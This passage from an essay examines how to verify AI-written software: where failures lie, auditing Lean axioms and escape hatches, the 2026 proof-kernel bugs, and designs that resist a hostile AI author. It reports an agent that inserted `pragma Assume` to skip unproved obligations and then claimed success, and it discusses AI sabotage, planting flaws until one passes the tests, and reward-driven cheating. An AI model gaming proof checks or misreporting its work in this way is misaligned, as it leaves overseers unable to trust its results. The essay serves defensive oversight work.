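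- FrodoKEM is an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number. This is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the error.
- SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, derives its keys from several values joined in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. The opening exchange still worked, because it does not use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp's program talked to OpenSSH.

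If the SSH program had only connected to another copy of itself, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the error would have stayed hidden. Philipp calls the FrodoKEM case a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "missing" would be more accurate than "wrong", because according to his own table there was no specification of what the code should compute.

In a third failure, the agent bypassed parts of the proof. It could not prove some obligations in an early version of another encryption module, so it added `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp told the agent not to do this. It later excluded code from the proof in many places instead, using the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. AdaCore, which makes SPARK's tools, describes an agent that similarly failed to prove its code and added many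 annotations to excuse the failed checks.

### Where the failures lay

The failures in these three sources can be counted by location. In the first column of figures, two of the shim bugs appear in the runtime row because one was Verdi's stack overflow and the other came from the behaviour of an OCaml library. The SPARK column omits the false proof, which a person caught before anyone relied on it.

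| Location | Distributed systems | lean-zip | SPARK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unverified surrounding code | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime, library or compiler | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Proof tool | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hardware model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 20 failures came from unverified surrounding code, and CompCert's front end adds more. Seven of the ten failures in surrounding code come from Verdi, so the exact share means little. It is still plausible that surrounding code fails most often, because it handles the network, the disk and hostile input, and a single mistake there is enough to cause a failure. The only hardware-model failures in these projects are CompCert's oversized PowerPC distances and seL4's exposure to Meltdown.

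The unverified code around a proven component is also the easiest place to improve. A project can prove more of that code, as Leroy did for CompCert, or test it heavily. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and these detect 13 of their 16 bugs. Specifications already account for both of the SPARK defects, and they will probably account for a growing share of the remaining failures as agents make proofs easier to produce, because no proof can establish that a specification is what people wanted.

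### Listing what a theorem assumes

The other locations, especially the proof tool, need an audit. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors try to mislead. It counts any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

An auditor usually starts with the axioms. Suppose an agent has proved that the archive program leaves files outside the folder alone. The command `#print axioms` might return this:

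```
'unpack_stays_inside' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sorryAx, Quot.sound]
```

Lean has three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, which mathematicians accept. `sorryAx` marks an unproved step in a theorem or in a lemma it uses, perhaps thousands of lines away. An axiom with an unfamiliar name may be an assumption that the agent added for convenience.

The list of axioms does not show whether the theorem means what its author says it means. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains which tests such code needs before a reader can trust it, and notes that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website that applied four such questions to its own 26 Lean files:

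| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the theorem say what the page says? | 13 statements claimed too much |
| Does it compile? | 2 files failed in the newest Lean |
| Does it use only the stated axioms? | 8 theorems now listed an extra one |
| Does a second kernel agree? | Six kernels accepted all 26 files |

The extra axiom, `Classical.choice`, was harmless. It appeared because a new release of Lean proved a basic fact about numbers differently. The site has since fixed all of these problems. This is only one site, but its errors were in the wording, so a kernel could not have found them.

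### Forbidding escape hatches

Some escape hatches never appear in the list of axioms, so an auditor also has to search the source code. The most common ones are:

| Tool | Escape hatch | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry` | Accepts a statement without proof |
| Lean | `implemented_by`, `extern` | Runs other code in place of the proved function |
| Rocq | `Admitted`, `Axiom` | Accepts a statement without proof |
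| Dafny, Verus | `assume` | Gives the solver a fact without proof |
| Verus | `external_body` | Trusts a function's specification without checking its code |
| SPARK | `pragma Assume` | Gives the solver a fact without proof |
| SPARK | `SPARK_Mode => Off` | Leaves code out of the proof |

With Lean's `implemented_by`, a programmer can prove a theorem about a slow, simple function and tell the compiler to run a fast one instead. The theorem is still valid and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual, but the program runs code that has no proof.

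A project can make its build fail whenever one of these words appears. Philipp decided against a complete ban because some code, such as networking code, has to stay outside the proof. He relies on instructions to the agent and on human review. A safer rule would allow the words only in a short list of files that the agent needs approval to change. Reviewers could then read those files in full, much as they read `unsafe` blocks in Rust.

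Lean also lets a file run programs while the compiler checks it, and a malicious program could tamper with what the auditor sees. The Lean manual therefore recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be malicious. The reviewer supplies the theorem's statement and the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the agent's proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and has the kernel check it again.

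### Kernel faults in 2026

All of this relies on the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found very few serious faults in Lean's kernel for many years, and then a burst of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs. Breitner supervised the development of con-leche, the kernel with a proof of consistency.

On July 22 Lean's developers fixed a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only with a program running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not affected. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it.

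De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the false proof to a missing check on nested types, such as a tree whose branches hold a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. If one of the original type's parameters appeared in none of its fields, the parameter disappeared from the helper type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could supply a meaningless expression for that parameter and use it to prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which any other statement can be proved. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of security flaws, notes that `#print axioms` lists no axioms for such a proof, so its output would not have raised suspicion.

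Nanoda did make this check, but it had an unrelated fault, which its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar's proof used an expression that Lean's kernel never checked and the older nanoda wrongly accepted. Gopinathan reduced the proof to its essentials and reported the Lean fault on July 28. De Moura's team had a fix ready within an hour. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the fault could be exploited even against comparator, and advised users to update nanoda as well.

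Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second kernels. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this practice to towing a spare car that also turns out not to work. He adds that people have found soundness faults in Isabelle too.

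Two days later, de Moura reported results that favour using a second kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with a specialised AI and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a fault in how the official kernel compared expressions. To save time, the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal and looked them up by a short numerical fingerprint. Two different expressions could share a fingerprint, so the kernel could treat them as equal. Running the official kernel again repeated the error, but kernels that independently computed the rules for the type rejected the proof.

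Paulson's statement may still be literally true, since people found these faults by searching for them, not because two kernels disagreed about someone's proof. But an overseer mainly needs to know whether a false proof would get past every kernel. Since the summer, an author would have needed a separate fault in each kernel to do that, as Kumar did with two. Checking a proof with several kernels can still fail if they share a design. Lean4lean, another kernel, also had the nested-type fault because its developer had copied that part from the official kernel.

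A false proof can also appear to have been checked without exploiting a flaw in the kernel's rules. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in a low-level function that cuts out part of a text. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had this fault. An auditor who looked only at Lean's tick marks would have been misled here too.

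Lean now has a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project in isolation with all five kernels it comes with. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, which could otherwise lead to a wrong answer. De Moura warns that the external kernels cannot yet handle the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The Lean Kernel Arena, where developers compare their kernels, lists 36 checkers.

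Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being asked. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes one contributor's bet that this will change, because companies reward models for finished proofs during training, and models trained on rewards often learn to cheat.

For ordinary verified software, kernel faults have so far mattered much less than gaps in what the proof covers. Neither of lean-zip's two bugs would have appeared in a list of axioms, and every kernel could have accepted lean-zip's theorems despite the bugs. The website's owner therefore also needs to fuzz the finished program, starting with the code that reads lengths and names from an uploaded archive.

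## Which designs catch sabotage as well as mistakes

The bugs in lean-zip, Verdi and IronFleet were accidental, but an author who wants the archive program to do harm can choose where to put bugs, which changes how useful each kind of check is.

### Averages and weakest points

Let $p_i$ be the share of an honest author's mistakes that fall in part $i$ of a program, and let $c_i$ be the probability that the checks catch a fault there. A mistake then gets through with probability

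$$\sum_i p_i\,(1 - c_i),$$

which is an average over the whole program. A saboteur who knows the checks will use the part where they are weakest, so sabotage gets through with probability

$$\max_i\,(1 - c_i).$$

Suppose the checks catch 99% of the faults in 99% of the code, and nobody looks at the remaining 1%. If mistakes are spread evenly through the code, about 2% of them get through. But a saboteur can put every fault in the unchecked 1%, so sabotage gets through every time. Better checking of the 99% would catch more mistakes but wouldn't stop the sabotage.

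A saboteur can also keep trying flaws until one passes the tests. Coding agents normally run a project's tests while they work, so they see the results before anyone else sees the code. If the tests have a 95% chance of catching each planted flaw, a saboteur who tries 50 independent flaws has a 92% chance ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) of finding at least one that passes. De Moura warns in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that an adversary can study the test suite and that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed way of testing. It helps if the owner keeps some tests secret or generates new ones for each version, but random tests will still almost never trigger a fault that needs one particular file name.

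A sound checker doesn't have this weakness, because its result doesn't depend on the author's intent. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects two overlapping borrows whether the author was careless or malicious. De Moura concludes that a proof "cannot be gamed". For the property it checks, a sound checker has $c_i = 1$ in all the code it covers, so repeated attempts don't improve the chance of getting a violation past it.

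He is right about the property the proof establishes. The author can still do harm that the property doesn't rule out, or look for a fault in the checker. An author who also writes the specification can write one that allows the harm. So if the author may be hostile, someone else has to approve the specification, the list of permitted axioms and the checker's settings.

### Experiments with planted flaws

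The collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem included a test with planted bugs. It also produced a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it behaves like CPython. OpenNET reports that the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 exceptions were known edge cases.

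Anthropic placed seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five of them, and the proof missed none.

Seven bugs are too few for a precise estimate. Random testing caught two, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The proof caught all seven, but a sound verifier rejects any code that violates its specification, so this result mainly shows that the specification was strong enough to exclude these bugs. Verus does not track what a function does beyond its specification, so an interpreter that gave every right answer and also copied files might have passed.

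Ka-Ping Yee wrote Pvote, a voting program of about 460 lines in a restricted form of Python, and in 2007 asked security experts to examine a version with deliberate flaws. They reportedly found some of the flaws and missed at least one. If so, even specialists reading a small program in a simplified language could not be relied on to find every flaw.

*Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier project with a somewhat larger program, a demonstration voting machine of about 2,000 lines of Java that Rice University used for a course assignment. The paper concludes that flaws were easy to introduce and difficult to detect in an audit. Java is memory-safe and has static types, but neither feature prevents a program from miscounting votes.

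David Dill, a computer scientist who campaigned for paper records of votes, thought line-by-line inspection was hopeless against tampering. VotersUnite, a campaign group, quotes him as doubting that anyone could show that even 1,500 lines are free of errors. He added that the software given to inspectors might not contain the tampering. The owner of the archive program can deal with this second problem by building the program from the reviewed source or requiring a proof about the exact binary that will run.

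Neither the interpreter experiment nor Yee's review measured what a capable and determined author could do. Each used one program and a small, fixed set of flaws. An AI author could try many more flaws and adapt to what the checks reject, perhaps over months and across many projects. It might also have written the specification. The experiments support the expected ranking, with a proof ahead of random tests, but they don't show how often sabotage would succeed.

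### What a person still has to read

The table below compares the designs for the archive program when its author may be hostile. Each cell lists what a person must still read, assuming that the owner has approved the theorems and interfaces and that an automatic check forbids escape hatches. "Shell" means the unproved code around a proved core, and "loop" means the few lines that take each entry from the parser and write it to disk.

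| Design | No crash or memory corruption | Exact restoration | Writes only inside the folder | Reads and sends nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict types (Rust) | All code, for crashes only | All code | Path check and all code that can open files | All code |
| Proofs about source (Lean) | Shell | Theorem, format definition and shell | Theorem, definition of `inside` and model of the disk | Shell |
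| Proofs about the binary | Theorem and its conditions | Theorem and format definition | Definition of `allowed` | Definition of `allowed` |
| Capabilities | All code, for crashes only | All code | One signature and the folder library | Two signatures |
| Small language for the format | Loop and `decompress` | Loop and `decompress` | Description, loop and `decompress` | Loop and `decompress` |
| Familiar language with heavy tests | All code | All code | All code | All code |

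In the first column, Rust and capability-safe languages rule out memory corruption but not crashes. Lean's pure functions always finish and return a result, so apart from running out of memory, the remaining risk of a crash is in the shell. A proof about the binary also covers crashes, but the owner has to read its conditions, such as the 64 MB limit and the model of the processor. The small language covers only the parser it generates. Crashes are the least serious item in the table because the website can restart the program. An owner who is short of time could leave them to tests.

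If the author may be hostile, the theorem in lean-zip is not enough to ensure exact restoration, because `decompress` could satisfy it and still return anything for archives made by other programs. The owner also needs a theorem that `decompress` follows the published format, and someone has to read the formal definition of that format. The proof that OpenNET reports for the Linux kernel's zlib code concerns RFC 1950, the standard for zlib's wrapping. DEFLATE has a separate standard, so a reader would have to confirm that the definition includes it. The Lean row also includes the shell, because code between `decompress` and the disk could alter a correct result.

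The third column changes most when the concern is sabotage rather than mistakes. If the author is honest, a reviewer of the Rust version can read the dozen lines that check paths and trust that the rest of the program uses them. A hostile author can ignore `InsidePath` and open a file directly, either in the program or in a library it uses. An automatic ban on such calls solves this only if it covers the libraries too. The small language has a similar problem. Its description of file names prevents the mistake in the original loop, but `decompress` is still ordinary code, and a hostile version could open the login page directly.

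With capabilities, a person checks the third requirement by reading the signature of `unpack` and the shared folder library. For the fourth, they also read the signature of `decompress`. In Lean, someone has to read the shell too, because its `IO` type permits any kind of input or output.

Testing, in the last row, has the longest entries because the table covers code written by a hostile author. Testing would do much better against mistakes, because differential tests and a good generator of hostile names would probably find most of them.

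The binary proof is the only design that leaves no program code to read in any column, but it also needs by far the most machine work. Capabilities do nearly as well on the last two requirements with a tiny fraction of that work, but they do nothing for restoration. This is the main reason to combine designs.

### Combining the designs

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor planted in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Reviewers and tests had missed it, and Freund found it only because he was investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. On some systems the login service loaded the library into its own process, so code meant for decompression could interfere with logins. A capability-safe design would not have given a decompression function access to the login process, because decompression never needs it.

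The owner of the archive program could divide the work as follows:

- `decompress` runs in a WebAssembly component of its own with no capabilities, and has a proof that it follows the DEFLATE format.
- `unpack` runs in a second component. It contains a parser generated from a description of headers and names, plus the short loop, and it receives an object that can only create new files in one folder.
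- The website's own program, written in Rust without `unsafe` blocks, chooses the folder and starts both components.
- A Cedar policy decides who may upload to which folder.

Keeping `decompress` in a separate component is important because, inside a single component, nothing would stop a faulty or hostile `decompress` from using the folder that `unpack` holds. The separation adds some time, since the data has to move between the two components' memories.

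The owner would read these interfaces and this policy, here in simplified notation:

```
decompress(data: Bytes, limit: Int) -> Bytes
unpack(archive: Bytes, folder: CreateOnly) -> Result

permit (principal, action == Action::"upload", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

Someone also has to read the description of headers and names (about ten lines), the loop (three lines) and the code that chooses the folder, queries Cedar and calls `unpack` (perhaps ten more). That makes fewer than 30 lines written specially for this website, which a person could read in a few minutes even if an agent writes many thousands of lines of other code.

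The formal definition of DEFLATE is much longer. The published standard runs to 17 pages, and comparing it with a Lean definition takes an expert. But the definition is the same for every program that reads .zip files, so experts need to make this comparison only once. The same applies to the folder library and the WebAssembly runtime. lean-zip doesn't yet have the theorem about the format, so the owner would need differential tests instead. With only those tests, a hostile `decompress` could still corrupt the contents of some files, but it could not send them anywhere.

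Each layer also protects against faults in the others. If the proof of `decompress` relied on a bug in a kernel, the component would still have no access to files or the network. If the WebAssembly runtime had a bug, a hostile author would need code that exploits it and also satisfies the theorem. This protection is weaker when two layers rely on the same software. Rust's compiler and Clang, a common C compiler, both use LLVM to generate machine code, so a fault in LLVM could affect several layers.

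The combined program can still stop working, run slowly or fail on certain archives, and a saboteur could use those failures to annoy the website's users. The design also adds code that connects its parts. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, and 11 were in unverified code of this kind. The connecting code is short here, but it is the first thing to read and test.

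### A kernel as the checker

Proof kernels have the best record of checking work by authors far more capable than they are. Anthropic's *formalizing fermats last theorem* describes how teams of Claude agents proved the theorem in Lean. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from those failed attempts. The kernel checks each step regardless of how disorganised the author was.

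Given the kernel faults of 2026, it makes sense to run several independent kernels when the author may be hostile. De Moura adds that the company supplying the AI should not also supply the checker, because of the conflict of interest. Anthropic's library proofs meet that condition in an important respect, since the checker is Rocq, which Anthropic did not write and anyone can run.

### A compiler as the checker

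Compilers reliably catch accidental type errors, but they are much larger than kernels and have more gaps. Claude found type-safety faults in Rust, and Faisal reports that about 178 similar issues remain open. Anthropic describes the faults Claude found as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Using the same method, Claude also found more than 100 soundness bugs in the verifier for Linux's eBPF. These are more worrying because the verifier checks programs that may be hostile.

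A compiler can also accept a correct program and produce a wrong binary. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a search for such bugs in LLVM. At the start of 2026, the writer spent a few weeks building a fuzzer with an AI's help, and found and fixed five bugs in one part of LLVM. Later, AI agents found hundreds of plausible bugs in an afternoon, at a cost of more than $10,000. In many of them, the compiled program behaves differently from its source. Some of these reports may be wrong, but the search suggests that a hostile author with the same budget could find a bug to exploit. It seems unwise to rely on a compiler's types against such an author without a second barrier, such as a component boundary.

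### A model as the checker

Language models are useful reviewers, and they do much better when they know exactly what should hold. Anthropic collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed and asked Claude to find them in the old code. Faisal gives the results:

| Method | Bugs found, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Reading the code for flaws | 11 |
| Trying to prove the code correct, informally | 8 |
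| Informal proof, with the code's invariants supplied | 21 |

The last result is striking, but whoever supplied the invariants may have known where the bugs were, and a well-chosen invariant can point almost directly at a fault. Claude also found 316 other bugs, 127 of them new. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the wider project found flaws in macOS and in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that other security features depend on. Models therefore find faults that people have missed for years, but can still overlook about half of the bugs in a known set.

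All of these bugs were accidents, and Claude is not a weak model, so the results don't show how well a weaker model would catch flaws that a stronger author hid on purpose. This is a serious worry because a reviewer that misses half of all flaws gives a hostile author a good chance of getting one through on the first try, and repeated attempts raise that chance.

A weaker model can still do a lot if it doesn't have to judge the code by itself. It can run the kernels and search the source for escape hatches as well as any other program. Comparing a theorem with the owner's request is harder, and in the study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. The CPython project found that telling the model exactly what to ask helps, and a second model from a different company would probably help too.

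### A person without training

There is little direct evidence about people who cannot program. The 15 people who judged code better with TiCoder's example tests were programmers, and even researchers in formal methods misread some one-line formulas. A list of permissions looks easier to understand, because an entry like "may create files in your upload folder" requires no knowledge of logic.

Experience with phones is discouraging, though. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the permission lists that Android then showed people before they installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those who took an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Android's lists were often long and vague, and people saw them whenever they installed an app. A list that names only one folder would be clearer, but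 people might still approve it without thinking.

De Moura suggests that AI systems could explain specifications in plain language to non-experts. If the author may be hostile, a different system has to write the explanation, and it should see the specification but not the author's description of it. Even then, the non-expert is relying on a model's translation.

It is probably safer not to ask someone like the website's owner for approval in ordinary cases. An expert could set a default for all unpackers that allows access to one folder and no access to the network. The owner would then decide only when a program requested more, and an unpacker's request to use the network is unusual enough that a person without training might well ask why.
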